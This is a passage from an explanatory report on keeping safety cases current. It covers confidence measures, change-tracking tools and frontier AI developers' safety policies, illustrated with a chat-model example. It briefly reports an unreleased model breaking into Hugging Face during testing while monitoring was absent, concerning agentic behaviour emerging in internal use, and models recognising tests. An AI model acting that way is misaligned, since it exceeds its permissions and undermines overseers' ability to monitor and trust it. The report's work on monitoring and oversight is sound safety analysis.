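Missing evidence is a bigger problem. If three of the four weeks had good figures and one had none, the missing week would have no effect and belief would rise to 0.91. If the feed stopped permanently, belief would stay where it was. The paper suggests increasing uncertainty while no new evidence arrives, but leaves the details to future work. For example, the developer could move a tenth of the belief to uncertainty for each week without a figure. One such week would change the opinion from 0.90 belief and 0.10 uncertainty to 0.81 and 0.19.

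### Can anyone trust the numbers?

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), a review conducted for NASA, examined twelve methods and found examples in which nine gave implausible results. Two of the other three had no worked example to test, and the third had an unsuitable one. Most of the methods' proponents had offered only an example with a plausible answer. The best evidence for the methods was an experiment with 31 Master's students and a survey of 21 safety experts, 13 of whom agreed that one method would make assessments more accurate.

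Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, discuss three kinds of counterexample:

- **Hidden weakness:** if 19 of 20 lower claims have high confidence and one has very low confidence, many methods still give the top claim high confidence.
- **Arbitrary division:** averaging two claims with 95% and 50% confidence gives 72.5%. If the author divides the first into ten smaller claims, each with 95%, the average rises to 90.9%.
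- **Insensitivity:** in one method, reducing confidence that the list of hazards is complete from 99.9% to 0.01% lowers confidence in safety only from about 90% to 86%.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that engineers should calculate confidence only after resolving the challenges and judging the argument sound. An argument with one very weak claim would never reach that stage. For the list of hazards, they multiply the 90% confidence in the lower claims by the confidence that the list is complete. The result is 89.9% when confidence in the list is nearly total and 0.009% when it is nearly zero. They call the division example contrived, because ten parts of a test campaign would each deserve less confidence than the whole campaign. That is true if the assessors lower each figure, but the formula does not require this.

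They also argue that numbers can clarify a decision. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, people understood the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure. But they accept that numbers can also mislead. Before the Challenger disaster in 1986, managers relied on risk estimates that were too low, despite engineers' serious concerns about the cold.

Their reply works well for a complete argument but helps little when evidence changes. Once someone publishes the bypass on 10 May, the chat model's safety case has an open challenge, so strictly speaking, the developer can't calculate confidence in the case until they resolve it. Bloomfield and colleagues do allow approximate figures for unfinished arguments, to show where engineers should look first.

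Subjective logic can produce a figure at any time, because it includes disbelief and uncertainty. Bloomfield and Rushby object that it tries to judge the argument's soundness, its strength and the challenges to it all at once. Combining the opinions about many claims into one could also hide the weakness again.

Hafver and colleagues avoid numbers for another reason, which is that a number does not show how much the person who chose it knew. *Certus* (2025) describes confidence with fuzzy sets, which allow partial membership of categories such as "high confidence". Its users write their own formulas for combining confidence. Before calculating anything, the software checks that these formulas follow 12 rules for handling challenges.

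For the chat model, the developer should use the three statuses to decide what it can still claim, and the numbers to decide what to investigate first. A fall in belief from 0.90 to 0.73 is a good reason to examine the feed, but not to suspend the service, because nobody has shown how often claims with a belief of 0.73 are false.

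## How much of the rechecking can software do?

Software can detect that a file that a safety case relies on has changed, rerun a prepared check, and mark the claims that depend on the result. It can also rewrite an argument that follows a fixed template. It helps much less when a change requires new reasoning.

The chat model's switch from version 4.1 to version 4.2 on 1 June illustrates the four tasks, from the easiest to automate to the hardest:

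| Task | What software could do on 1 June | What people must prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a change | Notice that the deployed model has a new version number | A link from the safety case to the release record |
| Repeat a check | Run the misuse tests on version 4.2 | Automated tests and a pass mark |
| Change a status | Mark G2 as "not known" until the results arrive | A rule that ties G2 to the tested version |
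| Rewrite the argument | Insert the new report, and narrow the top claim if the results are worse | A template, and a narrower claim with its own support |

### Detecting a change

The simplest tools record which files depend on which. *Towards the Co-evolution of Models, Code, and Assurance Cases*, by Meijer, Mahadevan and colleagues, presents CAID, a framework that connects development tools to assurance arguments and tracks the dependencies between them. They designed it for software that developers update continuously, so that the argument must be continuously maintained too.

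A dependency shows only that a change might matter. If someone corrects a spelling mistake in the chat model's test report, the software raises the same flag as it would if someone deleted half the results.

In *Checkable Safety Cases*, Cârlan, Petrișor and colleagues consider an earlier tool, MMINT-A, too cautious because it sends engineers to many safety case elements that a design change did not affect. When an engineer changes part of a design, MMINT-A puts the label "revise" on every element that refers to that part. It then follows the connections from those elements and puts the label "recheck" on others that refer to related parts of the design.

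Finding the affected elements is only part of maintaining a safety case. Cârlan notes in a 2021 literature review that ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, and UL 4600 both divide maintenance into two phases, in which engineers assess the impact of a change and then update the safety case. Cleland-Huang and Lutz (2019), in *Leveraging Artifact Trees to Evolve and Reuse Safety Cases*, describe a method for both phases that identifies the affected areas and recommends specific updates to the argument, the files behind it and the links between them.

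### Checkable safety cases

Cârlan and colleagues get more precise warnings by giving software some information about what each claim means. In a checkable safety case, a goal can have a type, such as "requirement satisfaction", and a link to one entry in a list of requirements. Engineers then define which changes would make each type of goal inconsistent with the design.

Cârlan and Ratiu (2020), in *FASTEN.Safe*, present a tool for experimenting with these safety cases. Cârlan and colleagues' main example is a system that drives a car through urban intersections. Its safety case responds to changes like this:

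| What an engineer does | What the software reports |
|---|---|
| Deletes the requirement to detect small objects and potholes | A goal refers to a requirement that no longer exists |
| Adds a requirement after choosing cameras for short-range sensing | No goal argues that the system meets the new requirement |
| Adds a requirement that does not trace to the safety goal above it | The requirement cannot support the argument for that goal |
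| Changes "medium range zone" to "long range zone" in a requirement | The old verification results are out of date |

ISO 26262 assigns integrity levels that set how strictly each part must be developed. A fifth check verifies that engineers followed the standard's rules when they divided a demanding level among several components.

These warnings identify the kind of problem, which helps engineers choose a repair. But they cover only changes that somebody anticipated. For other changes, Cârlan and colleagues suggest using MMINT-A's broader analysis. The warnings also depend on having every requirement, hazard and design as structured data, but engineers often keep this information in plain documents or in tools that other software can't read, especially for older systems.

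*Automating Safety Argument Change Impact Analysis for Machine Learning Components* (Cârlan, Gauerhof and colleagues, 2022) extends the work to changes in the inputs a machine-learning component must handle. For a pedestrian detector, the software analyses how such a change affects the datasets and performance requirements, then makes recommendations to the engineers. For the chat model, a similar change might be launching the service in a new country. Software could report that the misuse tests contain no conversations in that country's language.

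OMG credits Cârlan's later framework, Checkable Safety Arguments, for both the change labels and the consistency labels in the SACM 2.4 draft. In OMG's example, an assessor deletes an inference and replaces claim B with claim C. The assessor labels the deletion "consistent" and claim C "recheck", so a later reader knows to check the new claim again.

Toolmakers should not match these labels to MMINT-A's by name. In MMINT-A, "recheck" means that a change may have affected an element, whereas in SACM it means that a replacement seems consistent for now. Software could reasonably set SACM's "needsRevision" after a failed check, but a person usually has to judge whether a replacement is "consistent".

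### Repeating the checks with ACCESS

*ACCESS* presents a method in which engineers develop a system and its safety case together. In the first five of its seven steps, they plan, create and refine the safety case, verify the models and documents behind it, and evaluate the case as a whole. For systems that need checking in operation, the last two steps are to convert parts of the safety case to use live data and to evaluate those parts automatically.

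The method's prototype tool, ACME, stores safety cases in SACM. Each artifact can record a file's location and contain a short program that returns true or false. When an engineer selects "evaluate", ACME runs these programs and marks the elements that fail.

One program reads a spreadsheet of possible failures in the power supply of an underwater vehicle's proximity sensor. It calculates

1 − (rate of dangerous failures without effective protection / total failure rate of safety-related components).

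The result must exceed 0.9. In the published part of the spreadsheet, the two rates are 8.5 and 129 failures per billion hours, which gives 0.934. If an engineer discovered that the memory protection catches 94% of faults instead of the 99% in the spreadsheet, the first rate would rise to 13.5 and the result would fall to 0.895, so the next evaluation would flag the evidence.

The main case study concerns software that keeps the vehicle from hitting obstacles in an enclosed pond. The safety case claims that when the vehicle senses a close, stationary obstacle, the software slows it to 0.1 m/s. ACME checks a model of the software's behaviour and sends Isabelle, the proof-checking program, a proof that the model cannot become stuck. When a proof failed, ACME marked the solution that relied on it.

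To make part of the safety case dynamic, the researchers added a goal that the obstacle readings stay within a set range. They connected simulated sensor data to this goal, and the software checked it every 50 milliseconds. A reading outside the range invalidated that part of the safety case.

The evaluation must not control the vehicle. It reports whether the safety case is valid, and the vehicle's own software can use the report to decide whether to stop. This separation is sensible because an error in the evaluation software can't directly steer the vehicle. But it means the response isn't part of the argument, whereas D-Case can attach a script to a node. If the chat model's developer used ACCESS, the evaluation could report that G2 had lost its support, but a separate system would have to restrict access. The developer would need to test that this system acts on the report.

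The range check would also miss a sensor that sends no readings. Before the vehicle starts, the file contains zeros for all the distances and speeds, and zero is within the permitted range. The goal would therefore stay valid if no reading ever arrived. The file has a time stamp, so the developer could fix this by requiring a recent reading.

The *ACCESS* evaluation compared three ways of working, using a different engineer for each:

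| Way of working | Power supply unit | Navigation unit |
|---|---|---|
| Text documents | 505 minutes | 1,143 minutes |
| Structured models without ACME | 262 minutes | 502 minutes |
| Structured models with ACME | 87 minutes | 105 minutes |

Most of the saving came from verification and evaluation. For the power supply unit, these steps took 380 minutes with text documents and 4 minutes with ACME. The tool probably helped, given such a large difference, but only one engineer used each method, so the tool's effect can't be separated from the engineer's skill. The experiment also did not measure how many errors each engineer missed, so it doesn't show whether the checking was better with ACME.

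### Rewriting the argument from new results

In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) go further and have software rewrite part of the argument. Their framework covers design, operation and later changes to the system, but so far they have implemented only the design phase. Their example is a robot that measures radiation at four points in a nuclear storage facility. It slows down if radiation passes one threshold and stops at a higher one.

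They verify the robot's design with two sets of tools. PRISM calculates probabilities, such as the chance that the robot enters a forbidden zone. RoboChart and FDR4 check the control logic, including whether the robot can reach a state where it is stuck. Only the PRISM results update the argument automatically:

| Part of the safety case | How it changes |
|---|---|
| Top goal that the design satisfies the properties | Software regenerates it |
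| Strategy that divides the argument by property | Software regenerates it |
| Goal for each property, with its formula and PRISM result | Software regenerates it |
| Results from RoboChart and FDR4 | Engineers link them by hand |
| Placeholders for operation and later changes | Engineers insert them by hand |

When an engineer saves the file that lists the properties, a plugin runs PRISM, reads the results and writes a new GSN argument. An engineer who changes only the model of the robot needs to save the list again to update the argument.

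Software can also update a result without flagging that it has become much worse. The model uses an assumed 1% chance of entering a forbidden zone on each move, so the chance over four moves is at most 3.9%. If an engineer corrected the assumption to 10%, the maximum would rise to 34%. The property specifies only which probability to calculate, with no limit on it, so software could insert the 34% without reporting a failure. Engineers should add a limit to every property that needs one.

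Placeholders let engineers defer a claim that they can't settle before operation. The engineer adds "deferred=true" to the goal, along with a condition to monitor and an identifier that links the goal to the monitor's logs. The planned process then works like this:

1. If the monitor detects a violation, software marks the goal "Reopened" and attaches the log.
2. Engineers classify affected goals as valid, invalid or uncertain.
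3. They decide which evidence to replace first, based on its cost and the importance of the claim to safety.
4. Software repeats the cheaper checks, and people handle the complex ones.
5. Once the new evidence is in place, the goal's label changes to "EvidenceProvided" and its version number increases.

This would provide a data link, a status close to "not known" and some history. Abeywickrama and colleagues leave the monitoring and later updates to future work. They also do not describe how the placeholders that engineers add by hand would survive when the plugin regenerates the argument.

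Deferring a claim is reasonable only if the monitor can detect a problem before it causes serious harm. The robot's developer might defer a claim about a sensor that the robot checks constantly. The chat model's developer should not defer the misuse tests of version 4.2, because the weekly feed would reveal a failure only after people had misused the model.

### Updating an argument nobody prepared

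*Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* describes monitorability, assessability and updateability as the three dimensions of a dynamic safety case. It examines them for force limits, speed limits and hand-guiding in robots that work alongside people, and derives safety performance indicators and argument patterns partly from robot safety standards. It also proposes using a digital twin, a virtual copy of the robot, to reduce uncertainty about safety during operation.

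A safety case can do well on one of these dimensions and badly on another. For example, a sensor might measure how hard a robot presses against a person, and software could compare the force with a limit. If the robot keeps exceeding the limit, someone has to decide whether to slow it down, redesign its gripper or stop using it for that task. Each choice needs a different argument. ENTRUST can fill in blanks during operation, but only in an argument that engineers have already designed.

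A language model could draft an argument for a situation that no template covers. Before relying on such drafts, a developer would need to know how often the model fails to revise an affected claim and how often it changes a claim that should stay the same. The developer could measure both error rates by giving the model old safety cases and known changes, then comparing its revisions with those that experts approved.

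Even a low error rate can be a problem in a large argument. Suppose a language model revises each element correctly 98% of the time and its errors are independent. If a change affects 50 elements, the chance that the model revises all of them correctly is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. The errors might also be harder to find than broken links, because a wrong claim can still be well written. The chat model's developer should take particular care if the chat model drafts the argument about its own safeguards.

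### The risk of false confidence

An automatically refreshed safety case could mislead people because it looks current even if nobody has reconsidered the reasoning. Software may have checked only that the links work and the numbers are within their thresholds.

In Cârlan and colleagues' example, the engineers deleted the pothole requirement because detecting potholes and small objects hindered the system's performance. The software warned them that a goal now referred to a missing requirement. If they deleted that goal too, the warning would disappear and the safety case would be consistent again, but the car might still hit potholes. The software checks the argument against the list of requirements, but it can't check whether that list covers the hazards on the road.

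A formula can also differ from the claim it is meant to test, and repeating the check would not reveal the mismatch. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe one property as guaranteeing that warning-level radiation always makes the robot enter its slower Caution mode, but the formula requires every mission to reach a moment when the robot detects warning-level radiation and is in Caution mode. The property would fail if some missions encountered no radiation, even though that is harmless. A robot could also satisfy it by slowing down for one warning and ignoring the next.

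The checking programs need review for the same reason. The text of *ACCESS* describes a check of three transitions in the vehicle's control software, t4, t5 and t6, but the accompanying program selects t4, t6 and t7. This may be a typing error in an illustration, but a similar error in a real safety case could produce a reassuring result about the wrong part of the system.

Software such as Isabelle can verify mathematical proofs, and ACME can convert a safety case into a form that Isabelle checks for logical errors. But three claims in the *ACCESS* case study still need support: that the software accepts no navigation input from the operator, that engineers have validated the real software against the model, and that the modelling language is appropriate. If either of the last two is false, a correct proof about the model may not apply to the vehicle. ACME shows that these claims are still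 open, which is much better than letting a successful proof obscure them.

Converting more evidence into numbers makes automatic checks easier, but someone still has to decide whether each metric is a good test of the claim. *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (2022) proposes turning each piece of evidence into a metric or a logical formula, so that a query can highlight evidence that has become invalid. Its example is a camera-based emergency braking system.

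These are good reasons to limit what an automatic check can approve, but not to avoid automation. A manually written safety case can also create false confidence, because it looks the same after the system changes. If a developer releases updates every week, most of them may go unchecked without automation.

Software should have more freedom to withdraw support from a claim than to restore it, because a false approval can expose people to harm, while a false warning wastes time. Software can reasonably restore support automatically if people have already reviewed the same argument for the same conditions. For instance, if the developer returned to version 4.1 and the test report had not expired, software could treat the report as valid evidence again.

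A passing result on a new version deserves more caution. If version 4.2 can read images and version 4.1 could not, the new version might pass the old misuse tests without being tested on any images. A developer should therefore show, beside each important claim, the date software last ran the checks and the date a person last reviewed whether those checks were enough.

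## How do frontier AI developers and regulators handle change now?

Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI have published rules for revisiting their safety arguments. All three reassess when a model becomes much more capable, and Anthropic and OpenAI also do so every few months. Their rules are looser for changes that do not affect the model's abilities, such as a newly published way to bypass its safeguards. The companies present their arguments in written reports. Their policies specify what the reports must contain but do not require a structured notation such as GSN or SACM.

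### Safety policies and the law

The rules are part of what METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, calls frontier safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes these as protocols for keeping the risks of the most advanced AI models acceptable, and reports that twelve developers have published one. A typical policy sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and describes the safeguards a model needs once it reaches them.

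Developers' safety policies began as voluntary promises, but laws now refer to them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) explains that developers can show they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which requires them to give the EU AI Office a policy that meets certain criteria. California requires large developers to publish their policies and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate one. What counts as a violation is still legally unclear. The fines also give developers a reason to make vague promises, such as that a safety case "may" change, because vague promises are hard to violate.

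### Gains in capability

Google DeepMind prepares a safety case when a model reaches a Critical Capability Level, at which it could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company assesses each new frontier model before its first external release. It repeats the full assessment for a later version if that version is materially more capable and the gain could undermine the justification for accepting the risks. A better score on a benchmark unrelated to that justification therefore does not by itself require a new assessment.

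Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds, which are meant to warn it when a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If a model reaches an alert threshold but the company judges that the risks are acceptable and the critical level is still distant, it may change the threshold. Reviewers would need a record of any such change.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets separate triggers for publishing a new risk analysis of public and internal models. The company publishes one when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose relevant risks it has already publicly analysed. If it determines that a model used only internally could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. These risks include high-stakes misalignment, where a model is used in a setting where it could do great damage and pursues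 goals its developer did not intend.

Anthropic has also used a simpler trigger. In February 2026, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to make a case that it had dealt with the main misalignment risks. But Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and more subjective. It had therefore promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, the previous model, and it published one for Opus 4.6. This is a good trigger because it is easier to tell whether a model is clearly better than its predecessor than whether it can automate research.

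Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI also reassesses an existing model if a significant change in how people can use it makes the earlier reports "no longer reasonably applicable". The framework's examples include letting customers train the model further and adding significant new features. A chat model that gains the ability to run programs may be more dangerous even if the underlying model is the same.

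Test results can also go out of date even if the developer changes nothing. OpenAI treats the results of a single round of capability tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding ways to get better performance from existing models. It monitors these techniques and reassesses its tests as needed.

### Fixed intervals

Reporting at regular intervals helps catch changes that nobody recognised as a trigger for review. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the situation as of a date no more than 30 days before publication, and any information it includes from after that date may be incomplete.

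Some changes could therefore take almost seven months to appear in a report. Suppose Anthropic publishes a report on 1 January that covers the situation up to 2 December. If a safeguard weakens on 3 December and the change does not trigger a separate analysis, the next report may not be due until 1 July. Anthropic could fix the safeguard much sooner, but outsiders relying on the January report might not know it had weakened.

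Shorter intervals can also lead to rushed evaluations. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline because staff were improving how they drew out the model's abilities. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushing. Better tests may justify some delay, but doubling the interval also lets the evidence get twice as old. A developer could instead repeat quick automated tests often and run longer studies less often. OpenAI already distinguishes between automated evaluations and "deep dives", which can include laboratory studies and outside experts.

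Google DeepMind reviews its whole framework at least once a year but sets no fixed interval for reviewing an individual safety case. It promises periodic assessments of misalignment risk for models that might be able to undermine human control, but does not say how often.

### Safeguards that stop working

A capability trigger can miss a failure of the safeguards. Google DeepMind's safety cases "may be updated as a result of post-market monitoring", which includes information about incidents. The company sends material updates to a governance body for review, but Google DeepMind itself decides whether to make an update and whether it is material.

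OpenAI makes a firmer promise that if it finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards are not working as expected, it will check that evidence and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. It sets no deadline for the review. When it selects a safeguard, it also identifies a way to measure how well the safeguard works and a threshold for success, much like a safety performance indicator.

OpenAI's examples of claims about safeguards resemble parts of a GSN argument. One claim is that malicious users cannot get dangerous help because the model refuses and resists bypasses, and another is that monitoring stops malicious users before they cause an unacceptable amount of harm. In the chat model example, the published bypass would directly challenge the first claim, but the monitoring feed would still support the second. Keeping the claims separate makes it easier to see which parts of the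 argument the evidence still supports.

Anthropic focuses on whether it does what it said it would do. If one of its Risk Reports describes a safeguard, the company must either keep to that description or track and report noteworthy deviations, including temporary ones. It also discusses how they affect the overall risk. This requirement would cover a filter that staff switched off for a week. It is less useful if the filter stays the same while attackers get better, although each new report must also discuss how effective the safeguards are.

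### Conditions that depend on other companies

OpenAI published a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to explain how it meets legal requirements. It applies parts of the older Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) calls the foundation of its approach, to specific laws.

When OpenAI accepts a model's risks under these rules, it documents the reasons and "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". Of the three companies, OpenAI comes closest to recording validity conditions. For the chat model, one such condition would be that somebody publishes a working bypass. But OpenAI does not commit to monitoring each condition separately or to preparing a weaker claim to use if one occurs, both of which a ConSert would include.

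Some safety arguments depend partly on competitors' models. When Google DeepMind assesses a model, it can consider whether another company has an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, because releasing its own model would then add less risk. If the other company improves its safeguards or withdraws its model, this part of the argument becomes weaker even though nothing at Google DeepMind has changed. A developer who uses such an argument should record which competing model it relies on and check that model regularly.

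The other two companies restrict this kind of argument. Anthropic requires approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, if comparisons with other developers play a major role in a decision to go ahead. OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires only if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must also announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. These rules don't cover what happens when the comparison goes out of date.

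### The EU Code's model reports

Under the EU Code, OpenAI documents its risk assessments and safeguards in a Safety and Security Model Report. It updates the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined". OpenAI's examples are further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, new uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and a serious incident. OpenAI completes a new risk assessment before updating the report.

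Monitoring after release informs these assessments. OpenAI uses automated detection, human review, investigations and threat intelligence, and also draws on investigations of serious incidents. METR (2025) lists independent external assessors under post-market monitoring in an outline linked to the Code, so developers need not do all the monitoring themselves.

For its most capable models, OpenAI also decides every six months whether an update is necessary. It considers one unnecessary in any of three cases:

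- The model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under an appendix to the Code.

The first exception could leave a report out of date. A published bypass does not change what a model can do, so the exception would apply even if the safeguards no longer worked. Stelling and colleagues point out that new attack methods can make better safeguards necessary even when the model's capabilities don't change. The general duty to update would still cover the bypass, but only if someone recognised that it undermined the argument. The six-monthly check would be a better backup if it also covered whether the safeguards had become less effective.

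The second exception saves work if the new model replaces the old one, but if customers can keep using the old model, its report still matters. A regulator could limit this exception to models the developer is about to withdraw.

### How OpenAI's assessment of Astra changed

In August 2026, OpenAI had to revise a capability judgement within weeks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. With the right tools, a model at the Critical threshold for cybersecurity can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. In April 2025, OpenAI had no models with Critical capabilities and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

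On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests and expert assessments. By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company had concluded from further evidence that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

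For almost four weeks, the status of the claim "Astra is below the Critical threshold" was "not known". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI acted before it had a final answer. It paused work on Astra and had applied new monitoring since 7 August whenever the model used tools. This fits OpenAI's stated practice of sometimes treating a model as having crossed a threshold because it cannot rule that out. This is a sensible default for a dangerous capability, since a delay does less harm than a false approval.

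In a second event, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. Constantin reports that OpenAI had not been running its new monitoring on that model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. The lack of alerts was therefore not evidence that the model was behaving safely.

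The monitoring was missing because the developer had underestimated the model, a kind of mistake that monitoring could have helped to correct. If a developer monitors only the models it believes to be dangerous, it may never discover that it has underestimated another one. A safety case should therefore not make monitoring depend entirely on the capability claim that the monitoring is meant to check. The main obstacle is that the new system, which is designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity, adds about 20% to the computing needed. OpenAI now requires it for reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on all models above a certain capability. Checking only a sample of activity would take less computing and could cover the rest.

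On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* named both events as signs of growing risk, and the company said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. By then, it had known for 11 days that Astra might be at the Critical level, so the update it had expected to make beforehand was late.

### When the policy itself changes

A new policy can change the standard a safety argument has to meet. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The company says one of them revised the threshold for models that could help develop new chemical or biological weapons. Two reports written a few months apart might reach different conclusions about the same model because the threshold had changed.

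The first of the five versions made a larger change. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. A reader who compares an old report with a new one therefore needs to know which promise each was meant to meet.

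The chat model's diagram has a similar weakness, because its context C1 is labelled only "Agreed limit on serious misuse". The developer should add the version and date of the document that sets the limit. Otherwise, a later change to the limit could make an old claim look stricter or looser than it was.

### Who decides

Of the three companies, Anthropic is the most specific about who is responsible. Under its policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report and then share it with the board and the Trust. An outside organisation must review any report that covers models capable enough to automate AI research and leaves out information needed to assess its conclusions. About once a year, another outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

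At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it. Google DeepMind refers only to "the appropriate governance function". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest version of the framework, calls the new governance section thin and notes that the framework relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

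These arrangements mostly name the people who approve a report. They are less clear about who must notice that the report is out of date. In the chat model example, the head of safety might approve every update, but someone else has to test the published bypass on 10 May and tell them the result.

### The chat model under these rules

Suppose the chat model is capable enough for all these rules to apply. The companies' policies would then require roughly the following:

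| Event | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bypass appears on 10 May | May update the safety case | Discusses the safeguards' effectiveness in the next Risk Report | Reviews whether the safeguards are sufficient |
| Version 4.2 replaces 4.1 on 1 June | Repeats the full capability assessment if a material gain could undermine the argument | Publishes a new analysis if 4.2 is significantly more capable | Reassesses if 4.2 could plausibly reach a threshold that existing reports do not address |
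| The feed is silent for a week in July | No specific rule | Reports the gap if it is a noteworthy deviation | No specific rule |
| The test report expires on 28 August | No fixed expiry for test results | Publishes a new Risk Report within six months of the last | Considers an update every six months |

The second row has the most serious gap. Version 4.2 might be no more capable than version 4.1 but refuse fewer dangerous requests. A rule triggered only by greater capability would not require new safeguard tests before the release, though a careful developer would run them anyway, and OpenAI may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model. Developers could close the gap by repeating the main safeguard tests for every new version.

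### How the policies score

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI assessed twelve developers' policies against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A developer that adopted the best practice found for each criterion would have scored 54%.

One group of criteria, risk treatment, covers putting safeguards in place and monitoring whether results stay within thresholds set in advance. The median score on these criteria was 21%. A developer that combined the best commitments developers have already made would have scored 54%, more than double the median.

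The assessment also criticizes phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which make it hard to predict what a company will do or tell whether it kept its word. It found commitments that had weakened over time without a clear justification. Unless companies publish their changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a change is a sensible adaptation or a lowering of standards.

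The scores measure whether a commitment exists, not how good it is, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. The scores also predate the 2026 versions of the policies. Stelling and colleagues accept that some discretion may be practical while the science is uncertain. A company could keep that discretion over its response and still make the trigger precise. For example, it could promise to review the safety case within 14 days of confirming a new bypass but leave the review's conclusion open.

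### The rules and the seven needs

| Need | Closest existing rule | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Data link | Reports describe test results and safeguards | A required link from each claim to current data |
| Validity period | Anthropic reports every three to six months, and OpenAI considers an update every six | Expiry dates for individual pieces of evidence |
| Validity condition | OpenAI records foreseeable conditions that could undermine its justification | A check for each condition |
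| "Not known" status | OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical capability | The same status for claims about safeguards |
| Propagation rule | Google DeepMind may revise its risk assessment after a material update to a safety case | A rule for each claim that rests on the changed evidence |
| History | Anthropic reviews past reports and decisions | A dated record for each claim |
| Response with an owner | Anthropic names the officers who approve reports | An owner and a deadline for each problem |

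The companies could meet several of these needs without adopting GSN or SACM. A Risk Report could end with a table listing each main claim's evidence, test date, model version, conditions and owner. Readers would then know what to check between reports, and the developer could later convert the table into data that software can monitor.

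## What would frontier AI safety cases need?

A safety case for a frontier AI model has to meet all seven needs. It also has to record facts that matter less for aircraft or robots, such as the exact setup that engineers tested, whether the model recognised the tests, and how much misuse the reviewers miss. Without these facts, a developer could connect every claim to current data and still misinterpret the data.

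Researchers have proposed several formats for frontier AI safety cases since 2025. The most useful one for changing evidence includes a risk estimate that the developer keeps updating after release and a deadline for acting when the risk rises, though one piece of evidence in it has already become less convincing.

### How frontier models differ from aircraft and robots

Engineers build an aircraft to a specification, and most of its parts behave the same way for years. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI developers instead train a model on a simple objective, such as predicting the next piece of text, and discover afterwards what it can do. A list of hazards written before training could therefore omit a dangerous ability that nobody expected.

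Developers also replace models far more often than airlines replace aircraft. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and by November had followed it with Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2. A test report valid for 180 days, like the chat model's, could outlast several versions, and the old results may not predict how the new model behaves. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a clear advance on earlier models, especially in simulated cyberattacks with many steps.

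An AI system can also become more capable without a new model version. Lee and colleagues note that prompts, further training and the software around a model can change its behaviour. Suppose the chat model's developer lets version 4.1 browse the web and run programs. Assumption A2, "The deployed model is version 4.1", is still true, but the misuse tests of 1 March did not cover those tools.

A model's owner can update it without telling the companies that build on it. A tutoring service that uses the chat model, for example, might learn about the switch to version 4.2 only when its pupils start getting different answers.

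Some behaviour appears only when people give a model long tasks. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before it let staff use Mythos Preview more widely as an agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the most concerning behaviour emerged only after that review, in monitored internal use. It concludes that developers should still test models before release but rely more on staged deployment and live data. This makes sense for problems that start small, but it is a poor way to discover an ability that could cause a disaster the first time someone uses it.

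Users also adapt to safeguards, unlike the weather an aircraft must withstand. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) explains that a release gives many more people the chance to find bypasses. Many of them may mean no harm, but if one of them publishes a bypass that works on any request, everyone else can use it.

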